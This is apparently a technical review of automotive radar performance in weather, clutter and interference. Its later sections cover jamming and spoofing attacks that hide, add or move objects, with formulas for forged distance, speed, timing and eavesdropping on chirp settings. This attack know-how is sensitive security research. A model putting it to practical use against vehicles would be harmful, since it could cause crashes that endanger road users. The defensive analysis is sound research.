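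These detections came from the sensors' built-in software, so the test measured more than echoes. It didn't fully test recognition, though, because Perez and colleagues accepted any detection close enough to the target's true position, however the sensor classified the object. They also tested only one radar and one camera, without rain or fog. Euro NCAP relies on data from public roads to assess rain, fog, dirt and ice, and Perez and colleagues expect these conditions to affect the sensors significantly.

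### Detection scores on real roads

Researchers use driving datasets to test object recognition directly. K-Radar, a public dataset from South Korea, contains about 35,000 frames of 4D radar, lidar and camera data, recorded on city streets, country roads and motorways in clear weather, fog, rain, sleet and snow. According to *Wavelet-based Multi-View Fusion of 4D Radar Tensor and Camera* (2025), it has 93,300 labelled objects. Researchers train a network on part of the data and score it on the rest by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the network finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections.

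In *RADE-Net* (2026), Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues trained a network on 4D radar alone. *DinoRADE* (2026) describes a network that adds camera images to a similar radar design. The table compares the two networks' scores for cars with those of Voxel-RCNN and MixedFusion, two systems without radar that both papers use as benchmarks.

| System | Sensors | Clear | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
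|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel-RCNN | Lidar | 81.8 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 46.9 | 37.2 |
| MixedFusion | Camera and lidar | 84.5 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 49.6 | 44.9 |
| RADE-Net | Radar | 60.7 | 85.4 | 55.4 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| DinoRADE | Camera and radar | 72.8 | 69.7 | 68.4 | 58.4 | 65.0 |

Lidar performs clearly better than radar in good weather and much worse in fog and snow. In rain, radar alone does no better than camera and lidar together, which is consistent with rain weakening radar signals and light by similar amounts.

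The radar network scores higher in fog than in clear weather. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute this to the labelled cars standing at different distances in different weather, which makes some conditions easier. The fair comparison is therefore between systems in the same weather. On the same fog test frames, radar scored 85 and lidar scored 49.

Small differences in score mean little. Leitgeb and colleagues report an overall score of 64.1 for their radar network, while *DinoRADE* gives the same network 66.7. The labels are also incomplete, and the same paper describes correct detections of parked and oncoming cars that count as errors because nobody had labelled those cars. Most evaluations also train and test on the same types of weather, as *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out, so they don't show how well a network performs in conditions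 missing from its training.

K-Radar is also a lenient test of position. It counts a detection if the predicted and true boxes share 30% of their combined volume, whereas KITTI requires 70%. A box of the right size for a car 4.5 m long can be 2.4 m too near or too far and still pass. When Leitgeb and colleagues raised the requirement to 50%, their radar network's overall score fell from 64.1 to 39.0. Most of that loss came from poor vertical placement of the boxes. The network usually located cars correctly on the road, and when only their outlines on the ground counted, its score fell much less, from 68.7 to 61.6.

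Neither paper gives a score for a camera alone, but *DinoRADE* reports that adding the camera to the radar raised the score for cars from 61.7 to 69.6 across all weather. The benefit depends on the camera having a view. The same paper estimates that weather partly or heavily blocked the image in about 12,300 of the 35,000 frames and blocked it completely in another 4,900.

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted the K-Radar recordings by how much the camera could see. Adding a camera to an existing lidar and radar detector raised its score from 77.0 to 81.5 in recordings with a clear image, but lowered it from 59.0 to 55.6 in recordings with a completely blocked image. With a different lidar and radar detector, the blocked camera cut the score from 38.8 to 25.4. The detectors had no reliable way to ignore a useless image. Park and colleagues then trained a network to estimate which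 parts of each image were usable, and this removed almost all of the harm. Their scores use the stricter 50% overlap, measured between outlines on the ground, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores in the table.

### Echoes from rain and snow

Rain weakens the radar echo from a car and produces echoes of its own. When Sezgin and colleagues recorded the empty hall, the radar detected raindrops out to about 5 m in light rain and 11 m in heavy rain.

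The echo from one drop is tiny, but the radar adds up all the drops in a resolution cell, the smallest block of air that it can separate by distance and angle. A cell gets wider and taller with distance, so it contains more drops. As a result, the echo from rain falls with the square of the distance, while the echo from a car falls with the fourth power. Li and colleagues give the ratio of the two for a pulsed radar. For a radar that uses chirps, it becomes:

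S_car / S_rain = 4σ / (π · r² · θ² · ΔR · η)

Here σ is the car's radar cross-section, r the distance, θ the beam width in radians, ΔR the range resolution and η how strongly a cubic metre of rain reflects. At twice the distance, the car's echo is only a quarter as strong relative to the rain's. The formula also fits the measurements in the hall. The radar detected heavy rain 2.2 times further away than light rain, which implies that heavy rain reflects nearly five times as strongly, and the rain rate was about six times as high.

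Rain echoes can form a false object close to the car. They can also hide a real one, because rain in the neighbouring cells raises the detection threshold that a weak echo has to pass. *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* (Roldan, Fioranelli and colleagues, 2024) lists uneven clutter and masking by other targets among the conditions that make detection with this kind of threshold much less effective. Speed is of limited help in telling rain from real objects, because raindrops fall mostly across the radar's line of sight and so have little speed towards or away from it. In the Ingolstadt tests, their echoes merged with those from stationary objects.

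4D imaging radar reduces rain clutter by dividing space into smaller cells. An imaging radar that resolves 1 degree horizontally and 5 degrees vertically has about a tenth as much rain in each cell as an older radar that resolves 4 degrees horizontally and has a single beam 14 degrees high. The imaging radar gets the full benefit only if it applies the detection threshold after working out the angles. If it applies the threshold earlier, to distance and speed alone, the car's echo is still mixed with all the rain at the same distance and speed. Adding antennas also doesn't remove water from the radar's cover.

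None of the three controlled studies included snow or spray, so there is less evidence for those conditions. The K-Radar dataset includes snow, where radar clearly outperforms lidar. When Leitgeb and colleagues trained their network to recognise several kinds of road user, its score for cars was 62 in heavy snow, 49 in rain and 40 in sleet. Sleet and rain contain more liquid water than snow, so a wet radar cover could explain the lower scores. However, the version trained only on cars scored better in sleet than in rain or clear weather, so the dataset doesn't establish whether a wet cover is the cause.

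### Ghosts and fading echoes

Radar waves bounce off flat surfaces such as metal barriers, walls and the sides of lorries. Echoes that arrive this way are called multipath and can create ghost objects.

Suppose a car is 50 m ahead and a metal barrier runs along the road 4 m to the right. Part of the car's echo bounces off the barrier before reaching the radar. It arrives from about 9 degrees to the right, after a trip only slightly longer than the direct one, so the radar places a second car 50.3 m away and 8 m to the right, which is 4 m behind the barrier. This ghost approaches at almost the same speed as the real car and lasts as long as the real car and the barrier are present, which gives a tracker little basis for rejecting it. The ghost lies off the carriageway on a straight road, but on a bend the road ahead may pass through the space behind the barrier.

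A wave can also bounce back from the car ahead, hit the radar's own car and make the trip again. That creates a ghost at twice the distance and twice the closing speed. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021) describes groups of false detections that persist from one measurement to the next as especially troublesome. Random noise is easier to remove, because it usually disappears in the next frame. *The Impact of 2D Segmentation Backbones on Point Cloud Predictions* (Muckelroy, Alsakabi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which a network processed three frames together to suppress this noise, and the average gap between its points and those of a lidar fell by 28%. Comparing frames is much less effective at removing a ghost that follows a real car.

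4D imaging radar only partly solves the problem. Its finer angular resolution locates the ghost more precisely, which makes it easier to reject if the software has the barrier's position. But the ghost is an echo from a real car, with a plausible strength and speed. Measuring height doesn't help with a barrier, because the ghost appears at the same height as the car.

Reflections from the road can make a radar briefly lose a car even in perfect weather. A wave that bounces off the road travels almost the same distance as the direct wave, and the two combine at the radar. If they arrive in step, the echo can be up to 16 times stronger than without the road. If they arrive out of step, it can almost vanish. With the radar and the car's main reflecting point both 0.5 m above the road, the bounced path is 10 mm longer than the direct one at a distance of 50 m and 12 mm longer at 42 m. That 2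 mm change is half a wavelength, enough to turn a strong echo into a weak one. At 50 m the two waves arrive only about 1 degree apart vertically, too close for an imaging radar with a vertical resolution of 5 degrees to separate.

### Stationary objects

A radar on a moving car measures every fixed object ahead as approaching at the car's own speed. That includes bridges, road signs, drain covers and parked cars, as well as a broken-down lorry in the lane. An older radar that barely measures height cannot easily tell which of these are in the way, and a car that braked for all of them would often brake for no reason. Many older cruise-control systems therefore ignore stationary objects unless the radar has already tracked them in motion.

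In this case the sensor receives a strong signal and the software discards it. In the test by Perez and colleagues, the radar reported a stationary target and nearby clutter barely affected its accuracy, which shows that the hardware isn't the obstacle. The test doesn't show whether a particular car would brake, because that depends on how the carmaker's software treats the report.

4D imaging radar helps most here because it measures height, but it can separate a lorry from a bridge above it only at short enough range. If the back of the lorry is level with the edge of the bridge, their echoes have the same distance and speed and are perhaps 4 m apart in height. A radar with a vertical resolution of 5 degrees can separate them within about 46 m. A car braking hard on a dry road needs about 35 m to stop from 80 km/h and about 93 m from 130 km/h, not counting any delay before it brakes. At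 motorway speed, the radar would therefore separate them too late for the car to stop, though the task is usually easier because the lorry and the bridge are at different distances. Wu and colleagues add that poor calibration and sidelobes, which are weaker copies of a strong echo at the wrong angle, also limit the accuracy of height measurements.

### Pedestrians, cyclists and telling objects apart

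A pedestrian reflects far less power back to the radar than a car does, with a radar cross-section of typically about 1 m² or less, compared with 10 m² or more for a car. Because the echo falls with the fourth power of distance, detection range falls much more slowly than cross-section. A radar that can only just detect a 10 m² car at 250 m would detect a 1 m² pedestrian at about 140 m, and a 0.1 m² reflection at about 80 m. The radar therefore usually receives an echo from a pedestrian at city distances.

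Recognising pedestrians by radar is much harder than recognising cars. When Leitgeb and colleagues trained a radar network on several kinds of road user, it scored 56.8 for cars, 41.0 for buses and lorries, 5.4 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles. They attribute the low scores for pedestrians and bicycles to weak echoes, sidelobes from larger objects that cover the smaller ones, and the small number of pedestrians and cyclists in the dataset. The network also confused cars with buses and lorries because their radar reflections are similar.

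Adding a camera helps a great deal. The network in *DinoRADE* scored 33.0 for pedestrians and 21.9 for bicycles. In fog, it scored 51.0 for pedestrians, against 15.4 for radar alone. The camera probably accounts for only part of the improvement, because *DinoRADE* also changed the training to suit small objects. In K-Radar's training set, pedestrians make up 24% of the labelled objects in fog, 1.6% in clear weather and none in rain. Both networks scored about 1 for pedestrians in clear weather and 1 or less in rain. These low scores reflect a lack of examples as well as the limits of the sensors, so they don't establish that radar loses pedestrians in rain.

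4D imaging radar gives a network more points, but standard products still return few. In *Accuracy- and Real-Time-Aware 4D Radar Preprocessing for Autonomous Driving Perception Systems*, Jung, Paek and colleagues (2026) tested four networks on data from the ARS548, an imaging radar made by Continental. The networks scored between 26 and 39 for cars, even with a lenient 30% overlap threshold. On K-Radar, which stores the radar's full table of signal strengths, three networks scored between 40 and 60. The roads and radars differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much detail a point cloud loses.

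Jung and colleagues merged five frames, which raised the weakest network's score from 26 to 32 but added little for two others. Merging adds noise from every frame, and it smears objects that cross the road, because the radar doesn't measure sideways speed and the software cannot fully correct for it.

Trained software can also replace the usual threshold and recover more of the scene. Muckelroy and colleagues divided the space around the car into small cells and used a lidar as the reference. Their best network found 64.8% of the cells that the lidar marked as occupied and wrongly marked 1.8% of the empty cells as occupied. A single horizontal layer of the grid has 120,000 cells, so a 1.8% error rate would still mean about 2,000 false ones per layer. Some of the errors may come from slight misalignment between the two sensors. The test took place on ordinary roads in Delft and didn't compare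 weather conditions.

The most accurate methods are still too slow for a car. Leitgeb and colleagues' radar network takes about 1.1 seconds to prepare each frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 15 m, though they had not optimised this step for speed. Jung and colleagues designed a faster method that reduces the full table to a point cloud while trying to keep the shapes of objects. It ran at 26 to 27 frames per second on a desktop graphics card, but its best score for cars was 60.0, about four points lower.

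## Interference and jamming that drown the radar's echoes

Another transmitter can hide a car from a radar even in clear air. It may be a second car's radar working normally, or a device someone is using to jam the first radar. The outside signal has an advantage because it travels between the vehicles only once, while the radar's own signal must travel out and back.

### A direct signal and an echo

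A radio wave spreads out as it travels. At distance R it covers a sphere with an area of 4πR², so the power through each square metre falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a radar transmits power P, its antenna concentrates that power forwards by a factor G, and the receiving antenna has an effective area A. A signal that travels straight from one car's radar to another's then delivers:

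P_direct = P · G · A / (4πR²)

An echo spreads twice. The object returns power in proportion to its radar cross-section σ, and the returned wave spreads over a second sphere of the same size:

P_echo = P · G · σ · A / (4πR²)²

Dividing the first by the second gives the outside transmitter's advantage:

P_direct / P_echo = 4πR² / σ

If a car with a radar cross-section of 10 m² is 50 m ahead, and another vehicle's radar with the same power and antenna is transmitting from the same distance, the direct signal arrives about 3,100 times (35 dB) stronger than the car's echo (4π × 2,500 / 10). For a pedestrian with a cross-section of 1 m² at 50 m, the gap is 45 dB. The interfering radar would have to be 2.8 km away for its signal to be as weak as the car's echo, although other vehicles usually block the path at much shorter distances.

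*Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formulas to interference that bounces off a third vehicle. A wave that reflects off a 10 m² car 50 m from both radars travels the same distances as the echo, so it arrives with the same strength.

Bad weather gives an outside signal a small advantage over the echo. At 50 m, rain of 50 mm per hour weakens the echo by about 2 dB and the outside signal by about 1 dB. The 0.1 mm film of water described earlier has a larger effect. It weakens the echo twice but the outside signal only once, which adds about 6 dB to the advantage of a transmitter with a dry antenna.

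### What the receiver removes

How much of the 35 dB survives the receiver depends on how closely the two chirps agree.

*Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (Longman, Mardiks and colleagues, 2026), a General Motors study, gives a slope of about 10 MHz per microsecond for long-range radars and about 30 for short-range ones. The radar in the earlier worked example has a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond, a chirp of 33 microseconds and a receiver that accepts beat frequencies up to 20 MHz. If a long-range radar interferes with it, the gap between the two frequencies changes by 20 MHz every microsecond, so the interfering signal stays within the accepted band for only 2 microseconds of each chirp. The receiver's filter blocks the rest, which cuts the average interfering power by 12 dB.

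The Fourier transform removes more of the interference, because the car's echo is a steady tone that collects in one distance cell, while the short burst sweeps through every frequency and spreads over all 667 cells. A second transform, across 256 chirps, adds up the echo in step and the bursts out of step. The table shows the interfering signal's strength relative to the car's echo at 50 m after each step.

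| Stage | Different slope | Same slope and timing |
|---|---|---|
| At the antenna | +35 dB | +35 dB |
| After the filter | +23 dB | +35 dB |
| After the first transform | −5 dB | +35 dB |
| After the second transform | −29 dB | +35 dB |

A single radar with a different slope therefore leaves the car easy to detect, but it raises the noise, which hides weaker objects first. A pedestrian 100 m away returns an echo 22 dB weaker than the car's, which leaves it 7 dB above the interference. Radars usually need 6 to 10 dB to detect an object, so a second interferer would probably hide the pedestrian. Each 12 dB of extra noise halves the radar's detection range for any given object.

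The loss of detections is easy to overlook. The detection threshold rises with the noise, so the radar reports fewer objects, as it would on an emptier road, instead of producing a burst of false detections.

When the slopes match, the gap between the two frequencies stays constant and produces a steady tone, just as an echo does. The filter passes either all of this tone or none of it. In the worked example, the tone passes if the outside chirp arrives within two-thirds of a microsecond after the radar's own chirp starts, and it produces a ghost object far stronger than a real car. If both radars start at the same instant, a transmitter 50 m away produces a ghost at 25 m, because its wave travels only one way. A timing difference of 0.1 microseconds moves the ghost by 15 m.

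Bazzi and colleagues expect such ghosts to be common, because manufacturers use a limited number of chirp designs. Most ghosts are probably short-lived, because the two radars' clocks run at slightly different rates. If the rates differ by one part in a million, the chirps slip apart by a microsecond every second, which moves the ghost 150 m each second. A tracker can reject an object that moves that fast, but a strong false tone can still spoil the chirps in which it appears.

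A wide sweep also gives some protection. In Bazzi and colleagues' settings, a front radar sweeps 150 MHz and its receiver accepts 100 MHz, so about 53% of the overlapping chirps from an identical radar get through, after allowing for the pauses between chirps. With the same receiver bandwidth, a corner radar that sweeps 1.5 GHz lets through about 5%.

### Simulations of dense traffic

Longman and colleagues simulated a six-lane motorway with concrete walls and 49, 143 or 334 vehicles, and varied the share of vehicles that carried radar. Each equipped vehicle had one, three or seven radars with randomly chosen settings. The test radar still detected its target more than 95% of the time in light traffic, but less than 20% of the time in the worst cases, when most vehicles carried many radars.

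Interference was worse in medium traffic than in heavy traffic, because vehicles block radio waves as well as emitting them. Only 23 of the 334 vehicles in heavy traffic had a clear line to the test radar, compared with 33 of the 143 in medium traffic.

The team then compared four ways to reduce interference. Giving radars in different positions on the vehicle separate frequency bands helped, but less as more vehicles carried radar. Making the waves of different radars oscillate in different directions suppresses interference by about 15 dB in principle, but reflections change the direction, and the benefit was moderate. Random delays between chirps made almost no difference, probably because the simulated radars already had varied settings. The best method assigned each radar its own time and frequency slots. It kept detection high, but it requires the radars to share a clock, for example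 from navigation satellites, and manufacturers to agree on the scheme.

Longman and colleagues also exposed real radars to as many as 30 interfering ones, in an echo-free chamber and outdoors. The measurements agreed with the simulation to within about 1.5 dB, which is good evidence for the signal model. Radars with similar chirps did the most harm. The simulation still relies on assumptions about future traffic and the number of radars per vehicle. The team considers today's interference manageable.

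Bazzi and colleagues studied a harsher case, in which every vehicle carries radar with identical settings. They simulated 8 km of motorway with three lanes each way and up to 270 vehicles per kilometre, using radar settings from a European proposal for a new band around 140 GHz. They counted a frame as lost if interference spoiled at least 5% of its chirps, and the system as failed if the radar lost three frames in a row, which takes about 77 milliseconds for a front radar. At 150 vehicles per kilometre, a front radar could receive signals from more than 20 others at the worst moments.

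One remedy for interference is to change the starting frequency at random, either once per frame or with every chirp. This also hinders an attacker who has to predict the next chirp. The result depends on the total bandwidth that the radars share. With 20 interferers and 1 GHz of shared bandwidth, the calculated failure probability is about 90% if the frequency changes every frame and almost 100% if it changes every chirp. With 3 GHz, the figures are about 24% and almost zero. In a narrow band, frequent changes make it more likely that every frame contains some collisions.

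Even 24% is very poor, since it means a failure roughly every tenth of a second. But the 5% limit is deliberately strict. If a front radar can work with almost 10% of its chirps spoiled, changing frequency with every chirp nearly eliminates failures in the model.

The model probably overstates how well that method works, because it checks only whether any single interferer spoils enough chirps to lose the frame and doesn't add up the chirps spoiled by several interferers. With the same settings and 3 GHz, 20 interferers would together hit about a quarter of the chirps, well above the limit.

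Two other measures had clearer effects. Having each radar transmit 25% of the time instead of 50% made failures about ten times rarer. Assigning frequency bands by direction of travel reduced the number of interferers but also halved the bandwidth available to each radar, and in most cases it made matters worse.

*Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar* (Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) tested radars that change frequency only when they detect interference. The simulator counts all the corrupted chirps in a frame and treats the frame as lost when they reach 20% of its chirps. It again has 150 vehicles per kilometre and identical settings, but each vehicle now carries one front radar and four corner radars. With collision avoidance, the radar measures the power from other transmitters during the pause between frames and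 moves to a new random frequency if it exceeds a threshold. With collision detection, the radar counts corrupted chirps during the frame and moves only if there are too many.

For front radars, collision detection worked best when bandwidth was scarce, and collision avoidance overtook it as bandwidth grew. As in the earlier study, changing frequency with every chirp was the worst method in a narrow band and the best in a very wide one. For corner radars, whose chirps are ten times wider, this method was clearly the best. It is hard to build, and Miccoli and colleagues think that radars now on sale most likely keep a fixed frequency.

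Both studies link reliability to bandwidth. Most long-range car radars share the single gigahertz between 76 and 77 GHz, where random frequency changes help least. This is one reason the industry is interested in the band around 140 GHz.

### Deliberate jamming

Jamming is deliberate interference. A jammer doesn't have to match the radar's chirp, and its user can ignore the limits on transmitted power that carmakers must follow.

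Jamming becomes less effective as the hidden object gets closer. If the jammer stays at a fixed distance from the radar and the gap to the car ahead halves, the car's echo becomes 16 times stronger and may reappear above the noise. If the jammer is on the car ahead, its signal also becomes four times stronger, so the echo strengthens only fourfold relative to the jamming.

In 2016, Yan, Xu and Liu presented an early jamming test on a production car in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* at DEF CON, a hacker conference. They drove a Tesla Model S towards a cart carrying their transmitter until the dashboard showed the cart as a car, and stopped 2 to 3 m away. The displayed car vanished as soon as they switched the transmitter on and came back when they switched it off. They got the same result every time, with different jamming signals and with Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance on or off.

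The test showed that jamming the radar can remove an object from a real car's display. The car was stationary, so the test didn't show how it would behave on the road. The short distance is not by itself a reason to dismiss the result, because for a jammer on the target the ratio derived above is smallest at close range, only about 8 for a 10 m² object at 2.5 m. At longer range, the difficulty is keeping the beam on the car.

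Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, attacked automotive-grade 77 GHz radars over the air with off-the-shelf hardware, and describe a way to remove real objects by adding noise. *Jamming case studies*, a page of results from an attack system called mmRAD, covers a radar that randomly shifts the start of each frame. The attacker was 15 m from the radar, and a vehicle drove away at about 9 m/s. Attempts to forge the vehicle's movement mostly failed because the random shifts displaced the false echoes. The system then switched to jamming with noise, which doesn't need precise timing, and the radar lost the vehicle.

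David Hunt, a doctoral student who works on radar attacks, argues in Duke University's *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate* that jamming the radar's whole field of view would immediately show that something was wrong. That holds if the car's software monitors the noise level and acts on it. A radar that only raises its detection threshold would report fewer objects without any warning.

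### Aiming at one moving car

Yeh, Choi and colleagues rate jamming as a moderate risk and forged echoes as a high one in *Security in Automotive Radar and Vehicular Networks*, an overview from before 2017. They argue that a jammer must keep working for as long as the attacker wants to hide something, while a forgery needs only a moment. A roadside jammer affects a passing car for a few seconds, and the attacker can hardly predict where and when this would cause a crash. A jammer in a following vehicle could interfere for longer, but the driver would have to stay close without arousing suspicion, pick out the victim's radar from all the others and keep a strong signal pointed at it.

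*Automotive Radar and Congested Spectrum*, an article in Microwave Journal, gives a typical long-range radar a field of view of 8 degrees to either side. A transmitter 10 m from the car's path leaves that field when the car is still about 70 m away, so a car approaching at 130 km/h from 250 m away would have it in view for 5 seconds. The article also warns that a strong jammer can still get in through the antenna's sidelobes, the directions in which it is weakly sensitive.

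The argument is weaker for an attacker who doesn't care which car is affected, because that attacker doesn't need to track one. The electronics have also improved, and mmRAD detects a radar's random timing and adapts its method automatically. But the victim was stationary in both the Tesla and mmRAD tests, so neither shows that an attacker can keep a jamming beam on a car at motorway speed.

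## Forged echoes that add, move or remove objects

Spoofing is more selective than jamming, which buries echoes under noise. The attacker sends a signal that the radar processes as an ordinary echo, so the radar reports an object at a distance and speed the attacker chose. Other cars' radars can create ghost objects by accident, but those usually drift away quickly because the two radars' clocks differ. A deliberate ghost has to keep a plausible position, speed and strength from one frame to the next.

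### Forging distance

An attacker can change the beat frequency, and with it the measured distance, by returning the radar's signal late or by shifting its frequency.

Delaying the signal is the simpler method. If a device on the car ahead receives the chirp, holds it for 67 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and sends it back, the signal arrives as if it had travelled another 20 m, 10 m in each direction. The radar then places a ghost 10 m beyond the device.

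Delay alone cannot place the ghost closer to the radar than the device is. If the device is 50 m away, the chirp takes 167 nanoseconds to reach it and another 167 to return. The device can add to that time but cannot shorten it, because that would mean sending the signal back before receiving it.

Shifting the frequency avoids this limit, because a chirp ties frequency to time. A device that raises the frequency of the returned signal brings it closer to the frequency that the radar is transmitting at that moment, so the radar computes a shorter distance:

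R_ghost = R − c · Δf / (2S)

R is the device's true distance, Δf the upward shift and S the slope of the chirp. In the earlier example, with a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond, an object at 50 m gives a beat frequency of 10 MHz. An upward shift of 2 MHz reduces this to 8 MHz, which the radar reads as 40 m. A downward shift of 2 MHz raises it to 12 MHz, or 60 m. Either way, the object appears to move by 3 × 10⁸ × 2 × 10⁶ / (2 × 3 × 10¹³) = 10 m.

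The distance the object moves depends on the slope of the victim radar's chirp. On a long-range radar with a slope of 10 MHz per microsecond, the same 2 MHz would move the object by 30 m. The attacker therefore has to know or measure the slope.

An attacker can also generate chirps instead of returning the victim's. Chirps repeat at regular intervals, so an attacker who has learned the rhythm can send a copy before the real chirp arrives. Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, give the sending time, counted from the start of the victim's chirp, as:

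t = (2 · R_ghost − R_attacker) / c

An attacker 50 m away receives the victim's chirp 167 nanoseconds after it starts. To create a ghost at 40 m, the attacker has to send a copy 100 nanoseconds after the chirp starts, before receiving it. A ghost at 20 m requires a copy sent 33 nanoseconds before the chirp starts. The attacker therefore has to predict the chirp's timing accurately, because an error of 20 nanoseconds moves the ghost by 3 m.

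### Making speed, strength and direction agree

The radar measures speed separately, from the change in phase between chirps. If a ghost gets 10 m nearer every second, the phase of its echo must also turn by 74 degrees from each chirp to the next in the radar of the earlier example. Otherwise the measured speed won't match the change in distance, and software can reject the object by comparing the two. Komissarov and Wool raise this objection to an earlier attack on the radar of a Lincoln MKZ test car, which forged speed only by changing the false distance over time.

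An attacker who generates chirps must correct for the difference between their clock and the radar's. A difference of one part in a million makes a ghost slide away and adds 150 m/s to its measured speed, which the radar then wraps into the interval of speeds it can measure. To keep the speed error below 1 m/s, the attacker must correct the clock difference to within about seven parts in a billion. The attacker's own movement adds another error, half what it would add to an echo, because the forged signal travels only one way between the attacker and the radar.

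A device that returns the victim's own signal has no clock problem, since the signal still carries the victim's timing. But the frequency shift that changes the distance also changes the speed:

Δv = λ · Δf / 2

A shift of 2 MHz at 77 GHz corresponds to a speed of about 3,900 m/s. The radar in the example can only measure speeds up to 24 m/s in either direction, so the reading wraps round many times and could end up anywhere in that range. *mmSpoof*, by Vennam, Jain and colleagues, describes an earlier 5.8 GHz reflecting device that forged distance but produced an arbitrary speed reading in this way.

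Their own solution uses phase wrapping to let the attacker set the ghost's distance with a large frequency shift and its speed with a small one. If the shift completes a whole number of cycles between one chirp and the next, the phase returns to where it started and the measured speed does not change. With chirps 40 microseconds apart, this happens at every multiple of 25 kHz, and each 25 kHz step moves the ghost by 12.5 cm. The 2 MHz shift in the example is exactly 80 steps. A further shift of about 5 kHz changes the speed by 10 m/s but moves the ghost by less than 3 cm.

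A forged echo must also have the right strength for its apparent distance. Echoes fade with the fourth power of distance, so the echo of a ghost that moves from 35 m to 5 m should become about 2,400 times (34 dB) stronger. Attackers usually have enough power for this because their signal travels only one way. Vennam and colleagues made a car at 35 m appear at 25, 15 and 5 m, raising the strength of the returned signal each time.

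Direction is harder to forge. The radar calculates it from the difference in phase between the signals at its receiving antennas, and a delay or frequency shift affects all of those signals equally. A ghost made by a single transmitter therefore appears in the same direction as the transmitter. In an example from Vennam and colleagues, their device could make a car 50 m away at 30 degrees appear 10 m away, but only at 30 degrees.

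A ghost confined to the transmitter's bearing can still appear in the victim's lane, because the nearer it is to the victim, the closer it is to the victim's path. A car in the next lane, 50 m ahead and 3.5 m to the side, is at an angle of 4 degrees. A ghost 10 m away on that line would be only 0.7 m to the side, inside the victim's lane. The fixed bearing is more limiting for a transmitter 10 m to the side of the victim's path. If the transmitter were 50 m ahead, a ghost at 25 m would still be 5 m to the side.

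### Attackers who know the settings

Komissarov and Wool assume the best-informed attacker, who drives ahead of the victim in the same lane and knows all the settings of the victim's radar. A single radar in the attacker's car measures the gap and the relative speed and sends the forged echoes. In each frame, the attacking radar receives the first two chirps, calculates the timing and the clock difference, and sends forged chirps for the rest of the frame. The two genuine chirps have little effect on the result because a frame usually contains at least 50.

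They tested this with two software-defined radios, which are general-purpose radios with computer-generated signals. One acted as the attacker and the other as the victim, and both operated at about 1 GHz. The setup was stationary, with 15 m cables connecting the radios and a fixed delay to simulate a distance of 60 m.

The first scenario was a false emergency stop. The measured distance fell from 60 m to zero in about 3.5 seconds, while the measured speed changed by 10 m/s every second, as it would behind a car braking hard. The second was a false acceleration, in which the car ahead appeared to pull away. Komissarov and Wool ran each scenario 15 times. The intended distances and speeds stayed within one standard deviation of the average readings. The distance errors were about the size of the radar's resolution, which was poor because a 28 MHz sweep can only separate objects more than 5.4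 m apart, by the formula given earlier.

The test shows that one transmitter can forge distance and speed together and keep them consistent. It used cables in place of antennas, so it didn't cover transmission through the air or include the real echo from the attacker's own car. Komissarov and Wool argue that the forged signal overpowers that echo. But a radar separates echoes by distance, so a ghost at 20 m need not hide a real car at 60 m, and the radar may report both. The real echo matters most in the false-acceleration attack, where the victim would still detect the real car at its true distance.

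Ordean and Garcia assume a less informed attacker, who knows the settings of the victim's chirps but not when they start. They found these settings in manuals and promotional material, and the settings were similar across products. The start times matter because a typical radar transmits and listens for only about 1% of each frame. The attacker's chirps repeat at a slightly shorter interval than the victim's, so many of them fall within the listening periods. Their timing relative to the victim's chirps keeps changing, which makes the ghost move. The attacker can influence the ghost's speed but has less control than one who follows every chirp.

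The victim radar was an INRAS Radarbook2, which engineers use as a reference when they calibrate and test driver assistance. It works at 77 GHz, so it is much closer to a car's radar than a 1 GHz radio is, but it isn't the sensor a carmaker installs. The attacker used an identical unit 4 m away. Nothing in the scene moved, and the victim's view extended only to 6 m.

The victim radar reported several moving ghosts. Ordean and Garcia count an attack as successful if the victim's processing derives a distance, speed or angle from the forged signal, which is a looser test than hitting a chosen value. An attacker that followed the victim's timing through a wire did significantly worse than this one because, they explain, exact synchronisation is extremely difficult to maintain. The short distance between attacker and victim was probably a handicap, because they found that 10 m gave much better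 control over signal strength.

They also describe spreading ghosts over several angles by sending identical chirps from two or more antennas in slightly different positions. The victim radar then detects a cluster of objects at the same distance but in different directions. This may not work at road distances, because two antennas whose spacing covers 1 degree at 4 m cover less than a tenth of a degree at 50 m.

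### Attackers who learn the settings by listening

A real attacker would probably not know which radar a passing car carries or what settings its maker chose. Graff and Humphreys studied how an attacker could find out with an ordinary radar, assuming only that the victim sends repeating frames of chirps. This is difficult because an ordinary car radar receives a narrow band of frequencies at any moment, while the victim's chirp sweeps quickly through hundreds of megahertz.

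In this method, the attacker first listens at one fixed frequency. Each chirp appears briefly as it crosses that frequency, and the pattern of crossings shows how often the frames repeat. In later frames, the attacker listens at other frequencies and works out the chirps' slope from when they cross each one. The attacker's radar then generates its own copy of the signal, compares it with the victim's and corrects the remaining errors, much as a radar follows a moving object.

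Graff and Humphreys tested this only in simulation, with the two radars 50 m apart and a relative speed of about 14 m/s. The first estimates were so rough that the victim's signal looked smeared out in distance and speed. After the corrections, half of its power lay within a band 0.54 m wide in distance and 63 Hz wide in frequency (about 0.12 m/s). The victim also changed the phase of its chirps in a random pattern, but the pattern repeated every frame, and the attacker decoded it by the twelfth frame of tracking.

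These figures measure how well the attacker can lock on to the signal. The study doesn't cover the attacker's own transmission, so it gives no error for a ghost. The simulated scene also contained only one victim. On a busy road, the attacker would first have to separate one car's chirps from those of many others.

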